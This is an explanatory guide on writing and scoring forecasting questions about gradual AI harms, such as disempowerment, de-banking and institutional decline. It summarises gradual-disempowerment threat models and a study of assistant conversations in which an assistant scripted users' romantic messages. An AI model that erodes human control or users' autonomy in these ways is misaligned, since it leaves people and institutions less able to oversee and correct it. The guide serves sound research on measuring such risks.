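# How to Resolve Forecasting Questions About Gradual and Structural AI Harms

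## What resolving a question requires, and why gradual harms resist it

A forecasting question asks about the future in terms exact enough for somebody to settle the answer later. Forecasters give each possible answer a probability and are scored once the answer is known. Public platforms carry such questions on elections, epidemics, wars, new technology and, often, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the harms that people fear from AI fit this format well enough, because a cyberattack or a crash happens on a particular day and newspapers report it. Other harms build up over years, as workers lose their place in the economy, officials stop checking what a machine recommends, or fewer people come to hold power. Questions about these harms are harder to settle because nobody can name a single day on which the harm occurred.

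### Criteria, sources and scores

A forecasting question's resolution is the decision on what the answer turned out to be. The resolution criteria are the written rules, fixed in advance, for making that decision, and the resolution source is the dataset, publication or body that settles the answer. For the question "Will the US unemployment rate exceed 6% in any month of 2028?", the source would be the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The criteria would name the exact series and specify what happens if the bureau later revises a figure.

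Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms to the point of pedantry, think through edge cases and name a fallback in case the source stops publishing. It also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough. These rules put questions about slow social change at a disadvantage.

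The guidelines include psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because "decline" is undefined, so even someone who could see everything in 2050 couldn't answer it. Metaculus suggests several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. Each of these can be answered, but none is equivalent to decline, since a country could show no decline on any of these measures while its allies distanced themselves.

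Resolution matters more when forecasts are scored, because the score depends on the answer. The Brier score for a Yes/No question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of Yes and o is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*).

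The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that came true. Here the 70% forecast costs 0.357 on a Yes and 1.204 on a No. The two rules part ways on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gave 99% to the wrong answer pays 4.6 and one who gave it 99.9% pays 6.9, with no upper limit, whereas the Brier score for a single Yes/No question never exceeds 1. (Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.)

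Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25.

But this honesty concerns how the question will resolve, which may differ from whether the harm occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a harm that does occur, but the question resolves No because of a poorly chosen statistic. The forecaster's Brier score is then 0.81 instead of 0.01. Such a mismatch between the written criteria and what the question was meant to ask is a spurious resolution. Forecasters who expect one will sensibly predict the statistic and ignore the harm.

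### Harms without a culprit or a day

Analysts used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone applies a system to bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division covers only the last step in a causal chain, and that technology also changes the situation in which people make decisions. They imagine one actor behaving better, such as a less malicious user or a more careful engineer, and ask whether the danger would shrink. Often it would stay about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

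Structural harms arise from the way many actors and institutions adapt to AI. For example, monopolies may grow because AI favours large firms, and workers may lose out because machines become cheaper than labour. Both can happen without any system malfunctioning or anyone breaking a rule.

The categories overlap. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake for fear that jerky driving would look bad beside competitors. A question could have asked about the crash, but it is much harder to write one about the competitive pressure that led to it. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later extended the structural view to AI's rapid integration across industries.

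The debate on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or irrecoverable decline, has the same division. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes collapse. One illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, none of which would end civilisation by itself. The accumulative path still ends in an event that could be dated, but a forecasting question that resolves only when society has irrecoverably collapsed is of little use.

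Gradual disempowerment may lack even that final event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives roughly the following reasoning.

1. Economies and governments serve human interests tolerably well, for all their wars and pollution.
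2. Votes and consumer spending help to keep them that way. So does the fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives off its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content.
3. AI becomes good enough to replace people in these roles, and competition punishes anyone who holds back. A firm that keeps slower human traders loses to one that does not.
4. Systems that no longer need people feel less pressure to serve them. Wages stop carrying purchasing power to most households, machines produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people want, and the state can fund and staff itself without its citizens.
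5. Trouble spreads from one system to the next, since economic power buys political influence and a state with powerful tools of persuasion can make it harder for people to organise.
6. People end up unable to reverse the process. In the extreme case they die out.

No machine disobeys anyone in this story. Early adopters do well, so others copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the company's share price falls.

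The fourth step matters most. People might keep their influence through ownership, living on dividends instead of wages and telling their own AI systems how to invest. But ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and a worker who loses her savings can return to work only if there are still jobs. So the argument depends on whether votes and property titles would remain effective once nobody needs the people who hold them. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the scenario is, and one reason it gives for doubt is that advanced AI might help people avoid it.

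Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the gradual scenarios leave out the public's response. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and people watch passively as their position erodes. But workers have resisted new technology before. Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and creative workers have already gone on strike over AI. Europe, China and the United States also have different institutions, so the harms would probably not progress at the same speed in each. Jedlička therefore expects branching paths that include backlash, regulation and perhaps revolt.

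Jedlička's critique is only partly fair to its targets. Kasirzadeh does describe citizens resisting surveillance, but their resistance provokes more of it, and the diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička acknowledges, assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. The Luddites do not refute this reason to expect resistance to fail. Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived, and they had the advantage of living in an economy that still needed their labor. The critique still gives forecasters reason not to be confident that events will follow a single smooth path. But it does not explain how to work out when resistance would succeed, and Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

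The critique still matters for writing questions. If backlash is likely, reversals are likely, and the criteria must cover an indicator that crosses a threshold and then crosses back. If countries diverge, questions about one country at a time are better. But conflict won't necessarily give a gradual change a clear date. Nobody can name the day the English crown stopped governing, even though kings lost power through a civil war, a beheading and a deposition that are all well dated.

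### Five obstacles

The most obvious difficulty is that gradual harms often have no clear date. An officer who studies every machine recommendation this year but approves most of them unread ten years later has given up control, but it is hard to say when. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until authority is gone. The paper suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might reveal the loss sooner, once researchers have formally defined what they are trying to detect.

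A change that is clear in the data may still have many causes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe potential for any of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people leaving feedback or users' trust in AI may also have changed, and the paper does not attribute the rise to any model. Judging how much of a change AI caused will be harder for a national employment rate than for one product studied over one year,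 partly by the company that runs it.

People also disagree about what the harm is. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Even complete records of who drafted what would not settle whether the members or their voters have lost influence, because definitions of disempowerment differ. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which finds the discussion "diverse and divided", reports three mechanisms of disempowerment from the work of the philosopher Adam Bales: AI exercises power over people, undermines their power to get what they want, or plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Drafting a speech does not fit the first mechanism, but the third could apply if drafts began to determine what members argue for. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a higher bar, under which delegation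 does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights and institutions that can undo the arrangement. Under the definition that Sharma and colleagues use, a speech that misstates the member's values would be enough.

The standards people use to judge a loss also change over time. Few people can find their position by the stars, and Sharma and colleagues cite the switch to satellite navigation as a loss of skill that disempowers nobody. Most people today would agree, though a ship's navigator in 1950 might not have. People surveyed in 2040 about whether they feel in control will answer by the standards of 2040. Kasirzadeh recommends regularly updating critical thresholds to reflect societal shifts, which may suit a regulator but does not suit a forecasting question. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens because they can affect forecasts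 that people have already made. A threshold that is lowered as people's expectations fall may also never register the decline.

Finally, people often like the interactions that may harm them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. In some conversations, the assistant wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages ("it wasn't me"), but others presumably got the result they wanted. Satisfaction would rise in these cases even as independence fell, so two accurate measures could point in opposite directions.

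Better measurement would help most with separating AI's effects from other causes. Researchers can compare firms or regions that adopt AI early with those that adopt it later, and they can follow a fixed group of users instead of relying on whoever leaves feedback. These methods rule out some rival explanations but rarely all of them, so someone still has to judge the rest. Measurement also helps when standards shift, provided it starts early and keeps the same definitions, because the data cannot be collected later. People still have to agree on which year to use as the baseline and on what counts as crossing a threshold when change is slow, although monthly data can date the crossing more precisely than yearly data.

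What counts as disempowerment, and how much convenience makes up for how much dependence, are value judgments, so nobody can settle them with data. The question writer can make these judgments while writing the criteria or leave them to whoever resolves the question.

Question writers have four main designs for dealing with these difficulties. The first uses an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm, such as labour's share of national income or one of the proposed metrics of human influence, and the question resolves Yes if the indicator reaches a stated threshold. An index threshold works the same way but uses a single number computed from several indicators by a published formula. In panel resolution, a specified group of people decides whether the harm has occurred and records its judgment. Graded resolution replaces Yes or No with a level or amount on a scale, and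 needs scoring rules that can handle partial outcomes.

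## Turning a worry into indicators with thresholds

An indicator with a threshold is the easiest of these designs to resolve, since someone only has to look up a number and compare it with the threshold. Most of the work comes earlier, when the question writer has to turn a worry that an expert can state in a sentence into a figure that a statistical office or research institute will still be publishing in 2030.

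The Forecasting Research Institute has turned dozens of worries about AI into forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with very good forecasting records, about which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team of writers then wrote forecasting questions from the answers, and an appendix prints the experts' prompts above the finished criteria. Two of these questions concern gradual or structural harms. CX30 is about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, and HS30b is about AI damaging social institutions. Both resolve in 2030.

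### From a sentence to criteria

The procedure has six steps.

1. State the harm in one sentence that names the cause, the people affected and how badly they suffer. Anything missing here will probably be missing from the criteria too.
2. List what people would observe if the harm occurred, and then what else could produce the same observations.
3. Pick the observations for which somebody already publishes a regular series. Otherwise whoever resolves the question will have to do original research.
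4. Set the threshold from the history of the series and from its noise.
5. Combine the conditions with AND or OR.
6. Try the criteria on past years. If they would have given a Yes in a year when nobody thinks the harm occurred, something is wrong with them.

For the fourth step, suppose that a measure of trust has fallen by an average of half a point a year, and that its yearly changes have a standard deviation of one point. If those changes are independent, the expected fall over four years is 2 points, with a standard deviation of √4 = 2 points. Even if the existing trend simply continued, the measure would reach a threshold set at a 2-point fall about half the time, and a fall of at least 4.6 points would happen about one time in ten. Sampling error and later revisions widen the range further, and real shocks tend to come in runs, so the fall needed to indicate that something has changed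 is usually larger than this calculation suggests.

A threshold can also be too high. McCaslin and colleagues asked for events with at least a 10% chance, but their interviewees still tended to propose dramatic and improbable ones. The writers sometimes made the event in a question more probable by removing conditions, which also made the question easier to read, but each condition they removed was part of what the expert was worried about.

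For the fifth step, McCaslin and colleagues advise joining weak signals with AND, which narrows the question, because these signals accompany the harm but also appear without it. They advise joining strong signals with OR, which broadens the question, because each would be convincing alone but would miss many versions of the harm. If five independent conditions joined with OR each have a 5% chance, the question has a 23% chance of resolving Yes. If one of the five has a 60% chance instead, the total is 67%, and forecasters will sensibly focus on that one and ignore the rest.

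### Five ways for criteria to fail

An online guide, *Best practices for question writing*, lists the common failures, most of them with examples from technical forecasting.

- Ambiguity: a term has several meanings, as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) does.
- Underspecification: the criteria don't cover a situation that could well arise. If a question asks whether software transcribes speech better than people do, what happens when a study finds that it does so in some fields but not in most?
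- Spurious resolution: forecasters once had to predict whether an incident in the contested South China Sea would cost lives. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted, though it had nothing to do with the dispute.
- Trivial pathways: the answer depends on something uninteresting. Progress in playing the game Angry Birds turned out to depend mostly on whether anyone competent bothered to enter the yearly competition.
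- Badly tuned parameters: a number is set where it makes the question pointless. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a few odd jobs hold out for odd reasons.

Trivial pathways are a particular danger with gradual harms because the published series nearly always measures something with many possible causes. On the forecasting site Manifold, the market *Before what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* resolves Yes for a given date if U-6, a broad measure of US unemployment, reaches 25%, or if labour force participation falls by a quarter from 62.5%. The criteria don't require AI to be the cause. U-6 reached about 23% in April 2020, during the pandemic, so a slightly worse lockdown would have met the threshold even though AI hadn't caused the job losses.

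On the sister market, Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, one commenter objected that bad economic policy could produce the outcome without any progress in AI. Another replied that unemployment reached 25% in the Great Depression and has never come near 50%, so only AI could explain such a figure. The reply has some merit, because a threshold well outside historical experience helps with attribution, meaning the judgment of how much of a change AI caused. But only the most extreme version of the harm would cross such a threshold, probably long after the harm had become obvious without a forecast.

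### CX30: shut out by a machine

The expert behind CX30 imagined a "warning shot" in which "lots of people are locked out of control of their own destiny" by an AI, for instance because it blacklists them. The table lists the parts of that prompt next to the criteria.

| The expert's prompt | The criteria |
|---|---|
| AI locks people out | AI systems do the restricting, or "are responsible for" it |
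| "Lots of people" | A share of one country's people, from 1% for assets to 10% for internet access |
| An important administrative domain | Any one of five: financial assets, voting, movement, internet access, housing or employment |
| Significant harm | A minimum duration of three months or a year, except for voting |
| An insufficient response, such as "security theater" | No condition |

Both the experts and the superforecasters rated CX30 the most informative of the 2030 questions they were given. Its five domains are a sensible reading of "administrative", and each is serious enough to count on its own, so OR is the right way to join them. The thresholds are less consistent. The question writers supplied real precedents for most of the conditions, none attributed to AI, and some thresholds are much further from their precedents than others.

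| Condition | Threshold | Precedent in the criteria | Threshold ÷ precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, by people | 1% of population, for a year | Nearly 800,000 UK bank accounts frozen in 2019/20, or 1.2% of the population at one account each | 0.8 |
| Assets, by value | 0.5% of GDP, for a year | Over $5 billion frozen in China in 2022, about 0.03% of GDP | 18 |
| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens | Disenfranchised US felons, about 2.5% | 2 |
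| Movement | 3% of residents, for three months | 81,000 people on the US No Fly List in 2016, about 0.025% | 120 |
| Internet access | 10% of population, for three months | None | n/a |
| Housing or employment | 5% of citizens, for a year | US sex offender registries, about 0.2% | 25 |

Britain had apparently passed the 1% mark for assets before anyone wrote the question. The requirements that a freeze last a year and that AI be the cause kept the answer from already being Yes, and neither is easy to check.

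Even the count is uncertain. *Financial Crime* (2021), from the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the nearest official figure: firms "exited" 761,437 customers in 2019/20 for reasons of financial crime. Exiting customers means ceasing to do business with them, not freezing their money, and the total includes lenders and other firms as well as banks. The figure equals about 1.1% of the British population, but the FCA puts it at 0.16% of customers because the reporting firms together had nearly half a billion customers in a country of 67 million people. The figure is therefore above or below 1% depending on whether one divides by people or by customer relationships.

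Duration is even harder to measure. *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?*, a consumer guide from Which?, explains that a British bank that is suspicious of an account must freeze the funds until the National Crime Agency clears them. The yearly counts don't record how long each freeze lasts. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) reports that, of the 34 firms the regulator asked for data, the middle half had suspended between 0.1% and 2.3% of personal accounts in the year to June 2023. Some firms could count only accounts, not customers, and the regulator decided that it could not produce reliable totals, so a moderator with fifteen minutes could not either.

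The criteria never define when an AI system is "responsible" for a freeze. The FCA notes that firms increasingly use AI to detect financial crime. Suppose a model flags a customer and an employee confirms the freeze. If the AI counts as responsible, the answer could change from No to Yes as banks replace old software with new, even if no more people lose access to their money. If it doesn't, banks could keep the answer at No by having an employee approve every case without reading it. Those approvals would be a good example of weakening oversight, but under the criteria they would count as evidence against it.

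The question is also too broad in two ways. It counts any country, so a bank's software could meet the asset condition by locking out a hundred people in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants. Another question in the same collection, on robots doing physical work, avoids this by requiring a population of at least 20 million. The internet condition covers "parts or functions" of the internet. If social networks voluntarily used age-estimation software to keep children out, which many parents would welcome, they might meet this condition in any country where children make up more than a tenth of the population.

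The question later appeared on public platforms. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* keeps the conditions almost unchanged but requires that "credible sources report" the event. The resolver therefore doesn't have to investigate, but an unreported lockout no longer counts. The only commenter complained that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment", which to them sounded more like an AI taking over a national government by manipulation, blackmail or force.

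The complaint is really about the title. The criteria follow the expert's idea of blacklists fairly closely, but a reader who sees only the title can't know this, which is why Metaculus asks writers to make the title match the resolution conditions. The commenter has also noticed a problem that a better title would not fix. A government or company could meet any of the five conditions by deliberately using AI to exclude people, while keeping full control of the system. The criteria don't specify whether that counts as disempowerment by AI or by the people who own it.

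Forecasts for CX30 have been far apart. The superforecasters gave it 16% on average and the experts 37%. Manifold showed 34%, from five traders, while Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9%, from 16 forecasters. With groups this small, the spread could come from ordinary disagreement about the future or from different readings of "responsible". *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting software company FutureSearch, suggests reading the forecasters' reasons and tightening the criteria if they argue about what the question means instead of what will happen.

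### HS30b: failing institutions

HS30b began as a worry about something close to gradual disempowerment. The expert pictured powerful, fairly general AI systems "wrecking important social equilibria/institutions (like democracies)" while people respond inadequately or don't seem to care. The writers split this into a test of AI's abilities and a test of social decline, and required both to be met.

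To pass the ability test, a single system must

- answer at least 85% of questions correctly in every subject of a large question-and-answer dataset, and 95% on average;
- explore every room on the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less, learning only from the screen and the standard controls;
- bring its developers at least $100 million, or comparable value if they work on a non-profit basis.

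For social decline, any one of these signs is enough:

- at least 2 million people (net) move from democratic to autocratic rule, according to scores from V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems;
- the share of Americans who tell the Gallup World Poll that they have friends or relatives to count on falls 15 percentage points below its 2023 level, adjusted for age;
- trust in the police, the political system or the legal system drops 30% from its 2022 value in the EU countries that belong to the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies;
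- riots and attacks on civilians worldwide reach twice their 2022 number in the conflict database ACLED or a similar source;
- a panel of scientific and political experts finds false or misleading information in at least half of a month's articles from the three most widely read online news sources.

The criteria omit the most important word in the prompt, "wrecking", which makes AI the cause of the decline. They require only that a capable system exists and that an institution somewhere is in trouble, even if the two are unrelated. They also omit the inadequate human response, as CX30 does. The writers could have kept it by using a panel. Another question in the collection, about AI causing more than a million deaths, has experts judge whether the world's response reduced the risk of a repeat.

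The V-Dem condition fails badly when applied to past years. According to Our World in Data, a research site that republishes V-Dem's classifications, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, an average of about 190 million a year and nearly a hundred times the threshold. The fall was uneven because V-Dem classifies whole countries, so a country's entire population changes category at once. Our World in Data gives India (1.4 billion people), Turkey (84 million) and Venezuela (28 million) as examples. Reclassifying a country as small as Slovenia, with about 2.1 million people, would be enough to meet the threshold.

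The condition appears to have been met already. The Wire, an Indian news site, lists Indonesia, which has around 280 million people, as the latest addition to the most populous electoral autocracies (countries that hold elections without meeting the standard for democracy). Summaries by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders put the share of humanity living in autocracies at 72% in 2024 and 74% in 2025, a difference of far more than 2 million people even after allowing for rounding. The condition can also be met without AI playing any part. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a rapid concentration of power in the US presidency. It finds the electoral parts of American democracy stable so far, but if they failed too, ordinary politics could add 340 million people to the number living in autocracies.

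The signs in the second half of HS30b are joined by OR, so once one sign is certain, the whole half is certain and the question depends only on the ability test. Even that may depend on something as trivial as whether anyone tests the system on a 1980s video game. A company with a system that runs whole departments has little reason to run that test, so a forecaster has to guess whether anyone will.

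The V-Dem condition is also ambiguous. A literal reading of "movement" could include 2 million people emigrating from democracies to autocracies. Comparing the number of people living under autocracy in two different years would count population growth as movement, and a population of 6 billion growing at half a percent a year adds 30 million people. The criteria give no starting year for this sign, although they do for the next three.

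The trust condition doesn't specify a survey, whether the 30% drop is relative (from 60% to 42%) or in percentage points (from 60% to 30%), or whether it applies to the average across countries or to any one country. If any one country counts, the condition could be met in 66 ways, because there are 22 countries and three institutions. The conflict condition is clearer, but a database can record more riots because its staff cover more places, and a single large war could double the attacks on civilians.

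These signs are weak signals in the sense described earlier, and the rule for weak signals is AND. Requiring all five would be too strict, since institutions could fail in a country whose people still have friends. A middle course is to require several, as McCaslin and colleagues do in some other questions, where any two conditions suffice. If each of the five signs had a 30% chance of appearing for unrelated reasons, independently of the others, at least one would appear 83% of the time and at least three only 16% of the time. (Counting signs treats them as equally important. An index can give them different weights.)

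The V-Dem indicator could also be fixed on its own. Counting countries instead of people would prevent one large country from deciding the result. Leaving out borderline cases would also help, since V-Dem's report on 2024, as Democracy Without Borders describes it, shows a "grey zone" of countries that measurement uncertainty could put on either side of the line. Our World in Data's *People living in democracies and autocracies* has a version that marks ambiguous regimes. Our World in Data's classifications go back to 1789, so a question writer could test any threshold on many past years before using it.

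### One condition rewritten

CX30's asset condition is worth rewriting because Britain has a usable data series. The harm is that automated systems cut large numbers of people off from their banks without an employee looking at the case first. If this happened, there would be more account closures, more complaints, more adults without an account and a larger share of decisions made without human review.

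Complaints are a poor indicator because there are so few of them. Which? reports that complaints about account closures involving financial crime concerns and similar restrictions nearly trebled after 2020/21, but only from 243 to 705. The number of closures is a better indicator. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the number of customer relationships that banks ended for financial-crime reasons in each year since 2016/17. A count limited to banks is useful because the FCA decided in 2021 to extend the reporting duty to about 4,500 more firms, and that change alone could make the total for all firms jump.

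Banks ended 45,091 relationships in 2016/17, 229,350 in 2019/20 and 453,230 in 2024/25. Over the four five-year periods in the series, the number grew by factors of 7.6, 4.4, 2.2 and 2.0. CX30's threshold of 1% of the population would now be about 690,000, only 1.5 times the latest figure. If growth merely matched the slowest five years on record, banks would pass that threshold by 2029/30, and forecasters would learn nothing about AI from it. A threshold of three times the latest figure would be 1.36 million, or about 2% of the population. The number more than tripled in the two earlier periods but not in the two later ones. The earlier periods probably deserve less weight, because they began just after the regulator introduced the return in 2016, when firms were still getting used to it. The evidence is also thin because there are only four periods and they overlap.

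Some errors will remain. A wave of fraud could push closures past the threshold even though many of the customers would soon have an account elsewhere, since the nine largest providers must offer a basic account to eligible people who can't otherwise get one. Conversely, the count would leave out accounts that a bank froze for months without closing.

That leaves the role of AI, for which nobody publishes a data series. Making it an additional condition in the same question would create a new trivial pathway, because the question would resolve No whenever the authorities failed to investigate. Asking about AI's role in a separate question is better, because a lack of evidence would then cancel only that question.

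> **Part A.** Will UK banks end at least 1.36 million customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in any one reporting year from 2025/26 to 2029/30? The source is the FCA's annual financial crime data return, for retail and wholesale banks only. The first figure the FCA releases for each year counts, even if it was released in reply to a freedom of information request, and later revisions do not. A customer who loses accounts at two banks counts twice. One year at or above the threshold is enough for Yes. The answer is No only if the FCA has released all five figures by 31 December 2031, on an unchanged definition, and all are below the threshold. Otherwise the platform cancels the question without scoring. **Part B.** If Part A resolves Yes, did banks end most of those relationships, in the first year that met the threshold, without an employee examining the customer's case beforehand?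 The source is the first published estimate from the FCA or a committee of the UK Parliament. An employee who approves a list of names without opening the individual cases has not examined them. If neither body has published an estimate by 31 December 2032, the platform cancels Part B, and Part A stands.

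## Combining indicators into an index

The fix suggested for HS30b, which is to require three of five signs, still ignores how large each sign is. A sign that just misses its threshold isn't counted, and one that far exceeds it counts no more than one that barely reaches it. An index uses the actual values, so near misses also count.

An index suits a harm that shows up in many places when no single indicator is convincing. For example, researchers have proposed an AI Power Disparity Index for concentrated power, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, groups occupations into baskets.

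Averaging also reduces random error. If three indicators have independent random errors of the same size, the error in their average is 42% smaller than the error in any one of them. But the indicators people pick for an index are often closely correlated. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) gives a correlation of 0.88 between two measures of online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. If the errors in three indicators were that closely correlated, averaging would remove only 4% of the error, and the index would nearly be counting the same thing three times.

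The main drawback of an index is that good results in one area can hide a serious failure in another. If users' satisfaction with an AI system rose while their independence fell, an index that averaged the two might not change. Separate questions are better when the indicators call for different responses, or when a bad result on one of them would be a disaster by itself. A platform can also ask about both the index and its parts.

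### A worked example

Suppose the worry is that people can no longer get an official to reconsider a decision about their welfare benefits. All the figures below are invented.

| Indicator | Scores 0 at | Scores 1 at | Value in 2030 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions issued without an official opening the file | 10% | 90% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Typical wait for a person to hear an appeal | 2 months | 12 months | 8 months | 0.6 |
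| Claimants who tried to reach an official and failed | 20% | 70% | 25% | 0.1 |

Percentages and months can't be added, so each indicator first needs a score on a common scale, a step called normalisation. Here the score is (value − lower goalpost) ÷ (upper goalpost − lower goalpost). The goalposts should be fixed numbers. If they are the lowest and highest values observed so far, a new extreme changes the scores of earlier years, and the OECD advises recalculating the old index when that happens. A forecasting question can't allow past scores to change after people have made their forecasts. Dividing each value by the best performer's is also risky, because the result depends on where the scale puts zero. In one example from the OECD handbook, an index of temperature and humidity rises slightly from one year to the next if temperature is in Celsius but falls slightly if it is in Fahrenheit.

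**Choose weights.** Give each indicator one point out of three for now.

The aggregation rule for an index can be an arithmetic or geometric mean. The arithmetic mean multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

- Arithmetic: (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.533
- Geometric: (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.378

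**The question needs a fixed threshold.** If the question resolves Yes at 0.5 or above, the answer is Yes with the arithmetic mean and No with the geometric mean. As with a single indicator, a threshold of 0.5 means little until someone has run the formula on past years.

With the arithmetic mean, giving the third indicator a weight of 2 instead of 1 lowers the index to (0.9 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.425, which changes the answer to No. Any weight above 1.25 would also change it to No.

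Goalposts also act as weights. With equal weights, each extra month of waiting adds 0.033 to the arithmetic index. If the upper goalpost for waiting were 7 months instead of 12, each month would add twice as much, even though the published weights would be the same.

The criteria need to fix the exact data series, goalposts, weights and aggregation rule in advance, along with what happens if a score goes above 1 or a series stops. If the survey of claimants ended and the resolver averaged the other two scores, the index would jump to about 0.75 under either rule.

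### Compensability

The arithmetic and geometric means differ in how far a good result on one indicator can offset a bad result on another, which the OECD calls compensability. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that scores 6 on all four. The arithmetic mean is 6 for both. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second, so uneven scores lower the result, although a high score still partly offsets a low one.

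Most discussions of which mean to use concern indexes of good things. With an index of harm, the direction of the scale can change how the question resolves. In the benefits example a high score is bad, and the low third score pulled the geometric mean down, so the index would reach the threshold only if the harm were fairly broad. Suppose the question writer had instead scored how much human contact remains. The scores would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the question would resolve Yes if the index fell to 0.5 or below. The arithmetic mean would be 0.467, which is still a Yes, but the geometric mean would be 0.330, which changes its answer from No to Yes on the same data. A geometric mean of harm is suitable if the question writer is worried about everything getting worse together, while a geometric mean of what remains is better if the worry is losing any one safeguard.

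The best-known case of a change in the rule is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income per person. For its first 20 years it used an arithmetic mean, which treated the three as perfect substitutes. UNDP switched to a geometric mean in 2010 to end this, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains. A defence of the change, NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, gives the reasoning: the less a country has of something, the more it should gain from an improvement. (NYU DRI is New York University's Development Research Institute.)

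A critic, replying in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), agreed that perfect substitution was dubious, but applied both formulas to the same data and found that the new formula by itself considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* found that the new formula also greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, which most users would probably not realise.

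Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean can change how much an indicator counts, even if the official weights stay equal. Under an arithmetic mean of three indicators, a small gain in the longevity score always raises the index by one third of the gain. Under a geometric mean, the index rises by about that amount multiplied by the index and divided by the longevity score. An invented country that scores 0.6 on longevity, 0.3 on schooling and 0.1 on income has a geometric mean of 0.262, so the gain counts for less than half as much as it would under an arithmetic mean.

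A question opened in 2009 on whether a country's HDI would fall could have resolved Yes because the formula changed. It is safer to name the underlying series and have the resolver calculate the index, even if the publisher later adopts a better method. The HDI's current normalisation method is still worth copying. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) set minimum and maximum goalposts for each indicator.

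### Foretell: from scenarios to metrics

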